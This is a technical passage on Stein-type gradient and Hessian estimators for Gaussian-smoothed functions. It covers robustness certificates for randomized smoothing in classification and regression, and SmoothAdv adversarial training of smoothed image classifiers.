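This is smallest at b = f_σ(x), where it equals d/σ² times the variance of f under the noise. Using b = f(x) adds d/σ² times (f_σ(x) − f(x))², so it works well only if f(x) is close to f_σ(x). The average of the m sampled values is a good substitute for f_σ(x) and requires no extra evaluations. Because this average includes each sample's own value, it shrinks the estimator's expectation by a factor of (m − 1)/m. Dividing the sum by m − 1 instead of m corrects this exactly.

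Suppose f is the hard vote and the base classifier is correct on 90% of noisy copies, so f is 1 on these and 0 on the rest. In the CIFAR-10 example, the error is 18.6 with no baseline and 5.9 with b = f_σ(x) = 0.9. With b = f(x), it is 6.2 if the base classifier is correct on the clean image, but still 18.6 if it is not, because f(x) is then 0. Even the best baseline leaves an error more than eight times the maximum possible length of the gradient.

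### How the error grows with dimension

For functions that change by at most L₀ per unit of distance, Nesterov and Spokoiny bound the second moment of one draw with baseline f(x) by L₀²(d + 4)². This bound grows like d², while the linear calculation gives growth like d. The cone f(x + δ) = L₀‖δ‖ nearly attains the bound, with a second moment of L₀²d(d + 2). Almost all the noise vectors have about the same length, so the function is close to L₀σ√d on almost all the noisy inputs. Subtracting f(x) = 0 leaves that constant in place. Subtracting f_σ(x) instead reduces the second moment to about L₀²d/2, and an antithetic pair gives exactly zero, which is the true smoothed gradient at the tip of the cone.

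With a good baseline, the second moment does not grow like d² for any L₀-Lipschitz f. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of f under the noise is at most σ²L₀² in any dimension, so with b = f_σ(x) the second moment is at most about dL₀². The backpropagated estimator averages gradients of length at most L₀, so its second moment is at most L₀². The bound is therefore about d times larger when the estimator uses function values instead of gradients.

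Wang and colleagues reduce the second moment's growth with dimension in another way, by estimating the derivative for one pixel at a time. They move that pixel up and down by a random amount while Gaussian noise perturbs the other pixels. The second moment is then at most (4/π)L₀²d. For convex functions with kinks, this lowers the number of optimization steps needed for accuracy ε from order d²/ε² to order d/ε². But each step takes 2d evaluations, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, so by their own comparison the total number of evaluations remains of order d²/ε².

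Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026), in *From Cursed to Competitive*, argue that dimension need not slow the convergence of value-based methods. They treat value-based gradient descent as ordinary gradient descent with a bounded disturbance. For strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, they prove that the average over many runs approaches the minimum at the same exponential rate as ordinary gradient descent, until it reaches a region around the minimum whose size depends on d. This rate is per step, however, not per evaluation. The disturbance contains the square root of the estimator's variance divided by the number of draws per step. If the variance grows like d, the number of draws per step must also grow like d to keep the region small, so a higher dimension still increases the total number of evaluations. The result also does not cover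 the loss of a neural network as a function of its input, because that loss is generally not convex.

Rescaling the estimate pixel by pixel does not help much either. The optimizer Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size, which often speeds up ordinary training. In *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026) calculate what Adam would measure with value-based gradients. For coordinate k, the mean square of an estimate from m antithetic pairs with small noise is approximately

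(‖a‖² + a_k²)/m + a_k².

The term ‖a‖²/m is the same for every coordinate, while the part that Adam needs, a_k², averages ‖a‖²/d across pixels. With d = 3,072 and m = 128, the common term is 24 times as large as the average a_k². When Dbouk and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters, value-based gradient descent with a well-chosen step size matched the version with Adam.

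### Noise in the function values

So far f has been a fixed function, but its evaluations can also be random, for example when f is a loss computed on a random batch of training data or the output of a classifier behind a randomized denoiser. If each evaluation in an antithetic pair has independent noise with variance τ², Ji and colleagues find that the noise adds τ²/(2σ²) to the variance of each coordinate, or dτ²/(2σ²) in total. For a difference f(x + δ) − f(x) with independent noise in both terms, the total added variance is at most 2dτ²/σ².

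*The Cost of Mismatch* (Chen, Qiu et al., 2026) studies this effect in language model training, where σ is usually tiny. With a million parameters and σ = 0.001, the additional variance can reach 2 × 10¹² τ². If both evaluations use the same batch of data, most of the noise cancels in the difference and the factor 1/σ² disappears. This is difficult in reinforcement learning because each perturbed model generates its own data. Chen et al. found the predicted growth in variance in experiments that varied σ with separately sampled data.

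This problem is less severe in randomized smoothing, because 1/σ² is only 16 at σ = 0.25. The factor d remains, so both evaluations of a randomized classifier should still use the same random seed where possible.

### When gradients do worse than values

When the loss has a jump, the value-based estimator becomes the better of the two. For the hard vote, the backpropagated estimator always returns zero, while the value-based estimator is noisy but converges to the true gradient as the number of draws grows.

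Very steep functions have a milder form of the same problem. Let f rise from 0 to 1 along a narrow ramp of width w, in one direction only, and let x lie in the middle of it. The gradient has length 1/w on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and a noisy input lands on the ramp with probability of about 0.4w/σ. The backpropagated estimator's second moment is therefore about (1/w²)(0.4w/σ) = 0.4/(σw), which grows without limit as the ramp narrows. The value-based estimator with baseline f_σ(x) = 0.5 has a second moment of about d/(4σ²), however narrow the ramp. The two are equal at

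w ≈ 1.6σ/d.

For the ramp of width 0.001 in the previous section, with one dimension and σ = 0.5, a single draw has a standard deviation of about 1 when the estimator uses function values and 28 when it uses gradients. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, function values give the lower variance only when the ramp width w is below 0.00013. This is a thirtieth of one brightness level in a single pixel, and few networks change their output from 0 to 1 over so short a distance. Backpropagation is therefore preferable for images unless f is discontinuous or the defender has no access to the network's gradients.

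Curvature also gives the backpropagated estimator variance. For a quadratic function, ∇f(x + δ) = a + Hδ, where a is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian, and the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of H. Near a minimum, where a is close to zero, this can exceed the variance of the value-based estimator with antithetic pairs. Averaging the gradients at x + δ and x − δ removes this variance because the Hδ terms cancel.

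### Estimating second derivatives

Sampling the value form of the second derivative gives the estimator

Ĥ_val = (1/m) Σᵢ f(x + δᵢ)(δᵢδᵢᵀ − σ²I) / σ⁴.

This Hessian estimator is unbiased for ∇²f_σ(x) by the same argument as before. Replacing f(x + δ) with half the second difference, (f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x))/2, cancels the constant and linear parts of f. The expectation stays the same because x + δ and x − δ have the same distribution and the weight has mean zero.

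Dropping the σ²I term generally biases the estimate, as the previous section showed. Ji and colleagues compute the result for a quadratic with Hessian H when the second difference divided by σ² multiplies uuᵀ alone, where u = δ/σ. The second difference divided by σ² is uᵀHu, so the expectation of the estimator is E[(uᵀHu)uuᵀ]. For independent standard normal entries, E[uᵢ⁴] = 3 and E[uᵢ²uⱼ²] = 1. A diagonal entry of the expectation is therefore 3Hᵢᵢ plus the sum of all the other diagonal entries of H, which equals 2Hᵢᵢ + trace(H). An off-diagonal entry is 2Hᵢⱼ. Together,

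E[(uᵀHu)uuᵀ] = 2H + trace(H)·I.

Replacing uuᵀ with uuᵀ − I subtracts E[uᵀHu]·I, which is exactly trace(H)·I. Halving the remaining 2H gives H. The corrected estimator for one draw is

(f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x))(uuᵀ − I) / (2σ²).

Omitting the correction can change the sign of an estimated curvature. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of −1 and 3,071 eigenvalues of 0.01. Its trace is about 29.7, so in the direction where the true curvature is −1, the uncorrected estimator gives −2 + 29.7 = 27.7 on average. More draws reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias. In Ji and colleagues' simulation on a quadratic, the error was 6.0 without the correction and 0.08 with it.

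The Hessian estimator has higher variance than the gradient estimator because it has d² entries. The squared entries of uuᵀ − I sum to d(d + 1) on average, so a constant c in f adds c²d(d + 1)/σ⁴ to the second moment of one draw. In the CIFAR-10 example, the resulting error after 128 draws is about 3,900 in Frobenius norm. If f takes values between 0 and 1 and its smoothed value is 0.9, the Frobenius norm of the smoothed Hessian is at most 0.3√2/σ² ≈ 6.8, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

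Gradients again help. For the linear function, one draw of the gradient form, δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ/σ², has second moment d‖a‖²/σ², which grows like d instead of d². The following typical errors are for the linear function with c = 0.9, ‖a‖ = 0.70 and 128 draws or pairs:

| | True size | Values | Values minus f(x) | Antithetic pairs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
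| Hessian | 0 | 4,000 | 760 | 0 | 14 |

The entry for antithetic pairs in the second row is zero because a linear function has no second difference. For a quadratic, the corrected estimator's variance depends on d but not on σ, unless the evaluations are noisy. Ji and colleagues calculate that independent noise of variance τ² in all three evaluations adds 3τ²d(d + 1)/(2σ⁴) to the variance, and in their simulations the error closely followed this 1/σ⁴ scaling. Methods that divide by the estimated Hessian, such as Newton's method, amplify these errors in directions where the true curvature is small.

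Qiu and colleagues derive the best constant baseline for the Hessian estimator. It is an average of f(x + δ), weighted by the sum of the squared entries of uuᵀ − I. In high dimensions this sum is nearly constant, so the best baseline approaches f_σ(x), as it does for gradients. They also bound the variance for functions with slope at most L₀. Without evaluation noise, the bound grows like d³/σ². For a linear function, this is about 4d times the exact variance, which grows only like d²/σ².

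The estimator of Qiu and colleagues uses the average sampled value as its baseline. On test functions with 5,000 variables, its error was 3.4 to 8 times smaller than that of the central-difference formula without the identity correction. Some of that gain comes from removing the trace bias rather than from reducing variance. Reusing function values from earlier optimization steps reduced the error further, but it introduces a small bias because the earlier noise had a different centre. This bias is negligible only if the centre has moved by much less than σ.

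### Derivatives with respect to the weights

When the noise is added to the pixels, all these estimators give gradients only with respect to the input. The density of the noisy input does not depend on the network's weights θ, so the value form gives no formula for ∇_θ.

The usual way to train on noisy inputs is to move the derivative inside the average:

∇_θ E[ℓ(θ, x + δ)] = E[∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ)],

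where ℓ is the loss. This is ordinary backpropagation and does not use Stein's lemma. It fails if ℓ jumps as θ changes. Consider a classifier that returns 1 when a single input x exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Under input noise it returns 1 with probability Φ((x − θ)/σ), which clearly depends on θ, but the derivative of its output with respect to θ is zero at almost every noisy input. In this example Stein's lemma could still supply the answer, because raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering x. A deep network has no such correspondence between most of its weights and its input.

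One solution is to add noise to the weights themselves. With ε ~ N(0, s²I) and any loss J(θ), the value form becomes

∇_θ E[J(θ + ε)] = E[ε J(θ + ε)] / s².

The squared-error training loss, as a function of the weights, meets Lei and colleagues' conditions, so the identity holds for it. But the identity then gives the gradient of the loss averaged over perturbed weights, which is a different objective from the loss averaged over perturbed images. The dimension d is now the number of weights, so for a network with a million weights, 128 draws with a good baseline leave an error about 88 times the length of the gradient when the loss is locally linear. The section on smoothing over weights covers training methods of this kind.

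The other solution is to add noise to the output of a trainable module. Suppose that a module h_θ turns the image x into a vector, and that a fixed function f receives this vector plus Gaussian noise δ. The centre of the noise is now h_θ(x), which depends on θ. By the chain rule,

∇_θ E[f(h_θ(x) + δ)] = Jᵀ E[δ f(h_θ(x) + δ)] / σ²,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the module's output with respect to θ. Backpropagation supplies J, and Stein's lemma supplies the derivative of f from its values alone. This makes it possible to train a module in front of a classifier that the defender can query but not differentiate. The relevant dimension is that of the module's output, so a module with a short output vector has a much smaller variance than one that produces a whole image.

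To train a module with Stein's lemma, one has to add noise to the module's output. Denoised smoothing adds Gaussian noise before the denoiser, so weighting the classifier's outputs by that noise gives a derivative with respect to the original image. Training the denoiser's weights with the lemma requires adding a second, independent Gaussian noise vector to the denoised image, which also changes the function that training optimizes.

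## Robustness certificates from the derivative identities

A certificate requires a bound on how far a class probability can fall when an attacker moves the input. The value form of the first derivative gives this bound for any network, because class probabilities and hard votes always lie between 0 and 1.

### A constant bound on the slope

Let u be a vector of length 1. By the value form, the slope of f_σ in direction u is

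u·∇f_σ(x) = E[(u·δ) f(x + δ)] / σ².

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most the average of |u·δ|. The component u·δ is normal with standard deviation σ, so this average is σ√(2/π), and the slope is at most √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ. Salman and colleagues gave this constant in 2019.

We can halve the bound on the slope by subtracting 1/2 from f. This leaves the expectation unchanged because u·δ has mean zero, and |f − 1/2| is at most 1/2. The slope is therefore at most 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ. No smaller constant works for every f, because smoothing a step function gives exactly this slope at the jump.

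A radius follows at once. If the attacker moves the input by a distance R, p_A falls by at most 0.40R/σ and p_B rises by at most the same amount, so the top class cannot change before

R = σ√(π/2) (p_A − p_B) ≈ 1.25σ(p_A − p_B).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this radius is 0.50, compared with 0.64 from Cohen and colleagues' formula. The difference is much larger for confident classifiers. Since p_A − p_B is at most 1, the constant bound gives a radius of at most 1.25σ, which is 0.31 for σ = 0.25. At that noise level, Cohen and colleagues certified 42% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5.

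### The half-space argument

The constant bound does not depend on the value of f_σ at x. If f averages 0.99 under the noise, it is close to 1 for most noise draws, which limits how steep f_σ can be at x. To find the steepest possible slope, we fix the average p = f_σ(x) and look for the f that maximizes E[(u·δ) f(x + δ)].

The answer is a half-space. Let h equal 1 where u·δ ≥ c and 0 elsewhere, with c = −σΦ⁻¹(p) so that h also has average p. For any other f with values in [0, 1] and the same average,

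(u·δ − c)(h − f) ≥ 0

at every noise vector. Where u·δ exceeds c, h is 1 and f cannot be larger; where u·δ is below c, h is 0 and f cannot be smaller. Averaging the inequality gives

E[(u·δ)h] − E[(u·δ)f] ≥ c(E[h] − E[f]) = 0,

so no f beats the half-space. For h, the expectation is the average of a normal variable over its upper tail, σφ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Dividing by σ² gives the bound

‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ.

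At p = 1/2 this equals the constant 0.40/σ, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule, this cancels the factor φ(Φ⁻¹(f_σ)) in the bound on the gradient of f_σ, so Φ⁻¹(f_σ) has slope at most 1/σ everywhere. Moving the input a distance R therefore lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most R/σ and raises that of any other class by at most R/σ. The top class remains the most probable as long as 2R/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and solving for R gives Cohen and colleagues' certified radius.

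Salman and colleagues offered this slope property as a shorter proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The original proof compares the noise around x with the noise around the perturbed input and uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, to find the worst classifier. The two proofs give the same radius because one half-space has the steepest possible slope at every point along the attacker's path, so it attains the bound found by adding up the slopes. The slope proof assumes only that the function being smoothed takes values between 0 and 1, so it covers the soft smoothed classifier as well as the hard one.

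This table gives the radius for two classes, with p_B = 1 − p_A, in multiples of σ:

| p_A | Constant √(2/π) | Half that constant | Half-space | Steepest possible slope × σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.386 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.176 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.23 | 2.33 | 0.027 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 3.09 | 0.003 |

A probability of 0.999 initially falls at less than a hundredth of the maximum rate, which the constant bounds assume is possible from the start, and it can speed up only gradually as the input moves. The input must move at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for the probability to fall from p_A to 1/2. This radius has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as p_A approaches 1, roughly like σ√(2 ln(1/(1 − p_A))), so each further increase requires far more noisy copies to agree.

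### Base classifiers with a limited slope

The worst-case half-space jumps at its boundary. If the base classifier's probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance, such a jump is impossible, and the slope bound can be improved. Average f over all noise directions except u, and let g(t) be the result at distance t along u. Pairing t with −t in the value form gives a weighted average of g(t) − g(−t), and this difference is at most 1 and at most 2Lt. A ramp of width 1/L centred at x attains both limits, so the slope of f_σ is at most

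L(2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

For L = 1 and σ = 0.25, this bound is 0.95, compared with 1.60 from the jump bound and 1 from the base classifier's own slope limit.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, connect this effect to sampling error. A small L also makes the sampled probabilities vary less, because the Poincaré inequality caps their variance at σ²L². The paper uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives narrower confidence intervals when the variance is small. If σL = 0.05, the variance is at most 0.0025. With 10,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.001, a Bernstein interval based on a sample variance of 0.0025 has a half-width of about 0.004, compared with about 0.019 for an interval that ignores the variance.

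Scaling up a network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, widens the margin p_A − p_B but also raises L and the variance. Delattre and colleagues change this conversion to better balance the margin against L and the variance. They report higher certified accuracy, including for networks that they did not retrain.

### Adding the gradient to a classification certificate

Among base classifiers with the same average under the Gaussian noise, the half-space gives the smoothed classifier its steepest slope. If the measured slope at x is smaller, the certificate can rule out that half-space. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) turned this observation into a general method. The method is to measure some local properties of the smoothed classifier, consider every base classifier with the same properties, and certify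 only the perturbations that are safe for all of them. If the only property measured is the smoothed classifier's value at x, this gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

Let G be the gradient of the top class's smoothed probability p. The most dangerous direction is −G, and the worst base classifier returns the top class on a slab between two parallel planes. Measured along −G in units of σ, the planes lie at w₂ and w₁, with w₂ < w₁. The radius is R = σr, where r, w₁ and w₂ solve

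Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p,
φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖G‖,
Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2.

The first two equations match the slab to the measured value and gradient, and the third determines where its probability drops to one half. The published corollary has the opposite sign in the second equation. When ‖G‖ is at its maximum, w₂ tends to minus infinity and the slab becomes the half-space.

Solving these equations gives the following radii, again in multiples of σ:

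| p | Value only | Half the maximum gradient | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 |

The gain is largest for inputs with uncertain predictions, where the radius is small anyway. At p = 0.99, even a zero gradient adds only 11% to the radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on Cohen and colleagues' networks, using 200,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The Euclidean radius improved only marginally, but the gains were much larger for attacks measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes and for attacks restricted to the red channel. These attacks usually cannot move the image directly against the gradient, and the gradient certificate extends further in every other direction. For a linear classifier, it covers the whole half-space on the correct side of the boundary,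 while the value-only certificate covers a ball. Uniform noise still gave better certificates than Gaussian noise for the sum of absolute changes, but it performs poorly against Euclidean attacks.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derived a similar certificate but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their bound is tight, meaning that some base classifier attains it, so a better proof could not get a larger gain from the gradient norm. Sampling error reduces the gain further. They therefore proposed a variant that evaluates the classifier at x + δ and x − δ and uses how often the two outputs agree, which takes fewer samples to measure than a gradient. Its gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also marginal.

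Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a Gaussian-smoothed probability equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all its derivatives at x together determine the function. They conclude that known limits on value-only certificates in high dimensions do not apply to certificates that use higher derivatives. This is correct in principle, but higher derivatives are hard to use in practice because the kth derivative has d^k entries, and even the first needs special estimators.

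### Certificates for regression

The gradient is more useful in regression, where a network predicts a number, such as an angle or an age, instead of a class. The goal is to find a radius around x within which the smoothed prediction f_σ(x) changes by at most a tolerance ε. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) derives such a radius from the variance C of f(x + δ) and the gradient G = ∇f_σ(x).

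Without the gradient, the argument takes one step. Suppose the attacker adds a vector v of length R. Shifting the noise by v is equivalent to reweighting it, so

f_σ(x + v) − f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ) A], with A = exp(v·δ/σ² − R²/(2σ²)) − 1.

Here A is the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original one, minus 1. It has mean zero and variance exp(R²/σ²) − 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the standard deviations, so the shift is at most √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). Setting this equal to ε gives

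R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

To use the gradient, split f into a linear part and a remainder:

f(x + δ) = f_σ(x) + G·δ + r(δ).

The value form gives E[δ f(x + δ)] = σ²G, and the linear part Gᵀδ has the same expected product with δ. The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with every coordinate of the noise. Since the linear part has variance σ²‖G‖², the remainder has variance C − σ²‖G‖². Variance is nonnegative, so C ≥ σ²‖G‖², with equality only for linear functions.

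The weight A splits in the same way, into v·δ/σ², which has variance R²/σ², and a remainder with variance exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ². When f and A are multiplied and averaged, the cross terms vanish. The two linear parts contribute exactly G·v, which is at most R‖G‖, and Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the contribution of the remainders. The largest possible shift is

√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R‖G‖.

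Zhang and Frank derive the bound with Lagrange multipliers, which also give the function that attains it. This function is the sum of an exponential and a linear ramp along the gradient. Because the bound is attained, no certificate can guarantee a larger radius from C and G alone; it would also need to use limits on the values of f. The bound increases with R, so a bisection search finds the radius at which it reaches ε.

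For σ = 0.5, C = 0.04, ‖G‖ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.15, the certified radius without the gradient is 0.5√(ln 1.5625) ≈ 0.33. Using the gradient increases the radius by a quarter, to about 0.42. In this case C − σ²‖G‖² = 0.0375, and at R = 0.418 the two terms are 0.108 and 0.042, which add up to the tolerance.

The new bound is tighter mainly because it uses the actual slope, since removing the linear part lowers the variance by only 6%. A variance of 0.04 alone allows a slope of up to √C/σ = 0.4, four times the actual slope. For small R, the variance-only bound grows like R√C/σ, while in the new bound only the term R‖G‖ is proportional to R and the remainder grows like R²/σ².

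A smaller gradient does not always give a larger radius. In this example, the radius is 0.47 when ‖G‖ is zero, falls to 0.33 when ‖G‖ is about 0.36, and rises to 0.375 when ‖G‖ reaches its maximum of 0.4, where f must be linear.

For a classifier, the closed formula is weaker than the half-space bound because it allows functions with values outside [0, 1]. If the hard vote is p = 0.9, the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.09 and the vote can fall by 0.4 before it reaches one half, so the variance-only radius is 1.01σ instead of 1.28σ. Many regression outputs are also bounded, so Zhang and Frank derive a second version for functions between −M and M that also uses the mean prediction. The worst-case function is then clipped at ±M. The radius has no closed formula, but the problem still reduces to one dimension, along the gradient, and they solve it numerically.

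### Results on rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank's main test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A network predicted the angle by which each of 100 test digits had turned, and the tolerance was 10 degrees. They compared the bounded version of their certificate, with and without the gradient, with α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme outputs before averaging. These are the mean certified radii at each noise level:

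| Method | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gradient | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| With the gradient | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.207 |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the main comparison, at 90% confidence and with the best σ for each method, the mean certificate was 0.210 with the gradient, 0.090 without it and 0.120 for α-smoothing. The gradient certificate was larger than α-smoothing's on 94 of the 100 digits. It certified 95% of the digits as both accurate to within 10 degrees and stable up to a radius of 0.15, compared with 39% for α-smoothing and 2% without the gradient.

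The gradient certificate has an advantage because it can be used with more noise. At σ = 0.75 and R = 0.2, the factor multiplying the standard deviation is about 0.27 in the closed variance-only bound and 0.05 in the bound with the gradient. More noise raises the variance, but the smaller factor means this has little effect on the gradient certificate. α-smoothing requires most individual noisy predictions to stay within the tolerance, and at high noise they do not.

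At σ = 0.06, however, the version with the gradient did worse than the version without it. In theory, this should not happen, because an extra constraint cannot enlarge the worst-case shift, and both versions used the same confidence level for the variance in the table. The lower figure probably comes from the numerical solution or from how the gradient's interval was handled.

The comparison with α-smoothing is also not quite direct. α-smoothing guarantees that the output stays near the base network's prediction on the clean image, while Zhang and Frank's certificate guarantees that it stays near the smoothed prediction. Both methods use the figure 0.9, but it is an acceptance probability in one and a statistical confidence in the other.

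The second task was to estimate ages from photographs of faces, with a tolerance of six years. The mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing. Using the gradient increased the mean radius by 30%, compared with more than doubling it on the digits.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit network at σ = 0.5. For the 82 digits where the attack succeeded within its search limit, the perturbation required was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. For two digits the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, so those certificates were wrong. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, which can happen at their 95% confidence level. But their intervals are valid only in the limit of many samples, and they give no interval for the mean prediction, whereas Cohen and colleagues' certificates use an exact interval.

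### Estimating the norm of the gradient

Both kinds of certificate need only the length of the gradient. Estimating the whole vector is impractical because, according to Mohapatra and colleagues, a useful estimate takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

The length of an estimated gradient is a poor estimate of the true length, because the errors in all d coordinates add up. If each coordinate has error variance V/n after n draws, the squared length is too large by dV/n on average. The remedy is to compute two estimates, X and Y, from separate draws and take their inner product:

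X·Y = ‖G‖² + G·(e₁ + e₂) + e₁·e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two errors. Independent errors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so e₁·e₂ averages to zero and has a typical size of only √d V/n. The number of draws needed to detect a gradient of a given length therefore grows like √d instead of d. Mohapatra and colleagues split their samples into two groups in this way. Zhang and Frank average the inner products over all pairs of draws, which uses the samples more efficiently.

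Suppose the input in the worked example has 784 pixels, the mean prediction has been subtracted as a baseline, and n = 10,000. The typical error of the estimated gradient vector is about 0.11, as large as the gradient. But the estimate of the squared length is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.001, which determines the length to within about 5%. At 90% confidence, allowing for the errors in both C and ‖G‖ reduces the radius only from 0.42 to 0.41.

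The baseline affects the certificate, as it did the gradient estimators. Zhang and Frank multiply the noise by the raw prediction, without subtracting a baseline. If that prediction averages 1 in the example, the standard error of the squared gradient length rises from 0.001 to about 0.017, and the radius falls to about 0.37. The radius does not always shrink as the gradient grows, so they search the whole confidence interval for the gradient length that gives the smallest radius.

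For classifiers, the confidence bound on the gradient norm can be too loose to improve the certificate. With 200,000 draws on a CIFAR-10 image, Mohapatra and colleagues' formula typically gives an upper bound on σ‖G‖ of about 0.04 even if the true gradient is zero. This is useful at p = 0.9, where the half-space argument alone gives a bound of 0.176. At p = 0.99 the half-space bound is already 0.027, so the measurement adds nothing. The two bounds are equal near p = 0.984, or a radius of 2.1σ. The measured bound shrinks like 1/√n, and matching the half-space bound at p = 0.999 would take about 30 million draws. This is consistent with Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments, in which most of the gains came at small radii and even 6.4 million samples per image brought no improvement at the largest ones.

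## Adversarial training of smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier only on noisy images. Salman and colleagues' method, SmoothAdv, adds an attack that finds points where the smoothed classifier does badly, then trains on noisy copies of those points. For the attack, they tried both ways of estimating the gradient of a smoothed probability, and only backpropagation gave a strong one.

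### The attacker's objective

For an image x with true class y, SmoothAdv looks for the point within distance ε of x that maximizes the loss of the averaged probabilities:

x̂ = argmax over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of −log E[F_y(x′ + δ)].

Cohen and colleagues had suggested an attack that maximizes the average loss, E[−log F_y(x′ + δ)], and found it ineffective. The attack does poorly because noisy copies that the network already gets wrong can dominate this loss. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on half the copies and 0.01 on the other half. The average probability is 0.5, so SmoothAdv's loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The average loss is 2.31, and nearly all of it comes from the second half.

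The attacker now has two options. The first is to push the bad copies from 0.01 down to 0.0001, which doubles the average loss to 4.61 but lowers the average probability only from 0.50 to 0.495 and changes no votes. The second is to push the good copies from 0.99 down to 0.4, which cuts the average probability to 0.205 but raises the average loss only to 2.76. An attacker who maximizes the average loss therefore prefers the first option.

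The gradients differ in the same way. In a two-class network, F_y is a logistic function of the margin z, the true class's logit minus the other class's. The average loss weights each noisy copy's margin gradient by 1 − F_y, which is largest for copies the network already misclassifies. SmoothAdv's objective weights it in proportion to F_y(1 − F_y), which is largest at the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the copy's vote.

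The average loss is suited to finding perturbations that also fool other networks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) maximizes it for this purpose, using averaged backpropagated gradients and no smoothed classifier.

SmoothAdv attacks the soft smoothed classifier, but the certificate covers the hard one. Salman and colleagues connect the two by multiplying the logits by β before converting them into probabilities, so that the soft classifier approaches the hard one as β grows. SmoothAdv uses β = 1, and they left open whether a larger value would strengthen the attack. A larger β would bring the objective closer to that of the hard classifier, but it would also steepen the network near its decision boundary, so fewer noisy copies of the input would have a useful gradient.

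### The training loop

For each batch of images, SmoothAdv does the following:

1. It draws m noise vectors δ₁, …, δₘ for each image and sets x̂ = x.
2. It evaluates the network at every x̂ + δᵢ, averages the probabilities of the true class, takes minus the logarithm, and backpropagates to x̂.
3. It moves x̂ along this gradient and, if x̂ has left the ball of radius ε around x, projects it back. The attack repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same noise vectors until it has taken T steps.
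4. It adds the same noise vectors to the final x̂ and updates the weights on the resulting m images, all with label y.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in adversarial training. In some runs, Salman and colleagues replaced it with DDN (decoupled direction and norm), an attack that searches for the closest misclassified point instead of the point with the highest loss in a ball. They kept ε at zero for the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and raised it linearly over the first ten.

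They reused the noise because, intuitively, it stabilizes the attack. The attacker then tries to maximize the same function of x̂ at every step. If the noise were redrawn each time, the function would change between steps, and progress on one set of noise vectors might not carry over to the next.

The weight update in step 4 computes the cross-entropy of each noisy copy separately, so it lowers the average of these losses. The attacker maximizes a different loss, but the average is an upper bound on it, so lowering the average at x̂ still works against the attack.

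### The bias from the logarithm

Let F̄ be the average of F_y over the m noisy copies and ḡ the average of its backpropagated gradients. SmoothAdv estimates the gradient of its objective by

−∇ log F̄ = −ḡ / F̄.

This is a plug-in estimator: it puts a sampled average where the formula has an expectation. Both ḡ and F̄ are unbiased, but their ratio is not. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the sampled loss −log F̄ has these expected values:

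| Draws m | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 128 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sampled loss | 2.31 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

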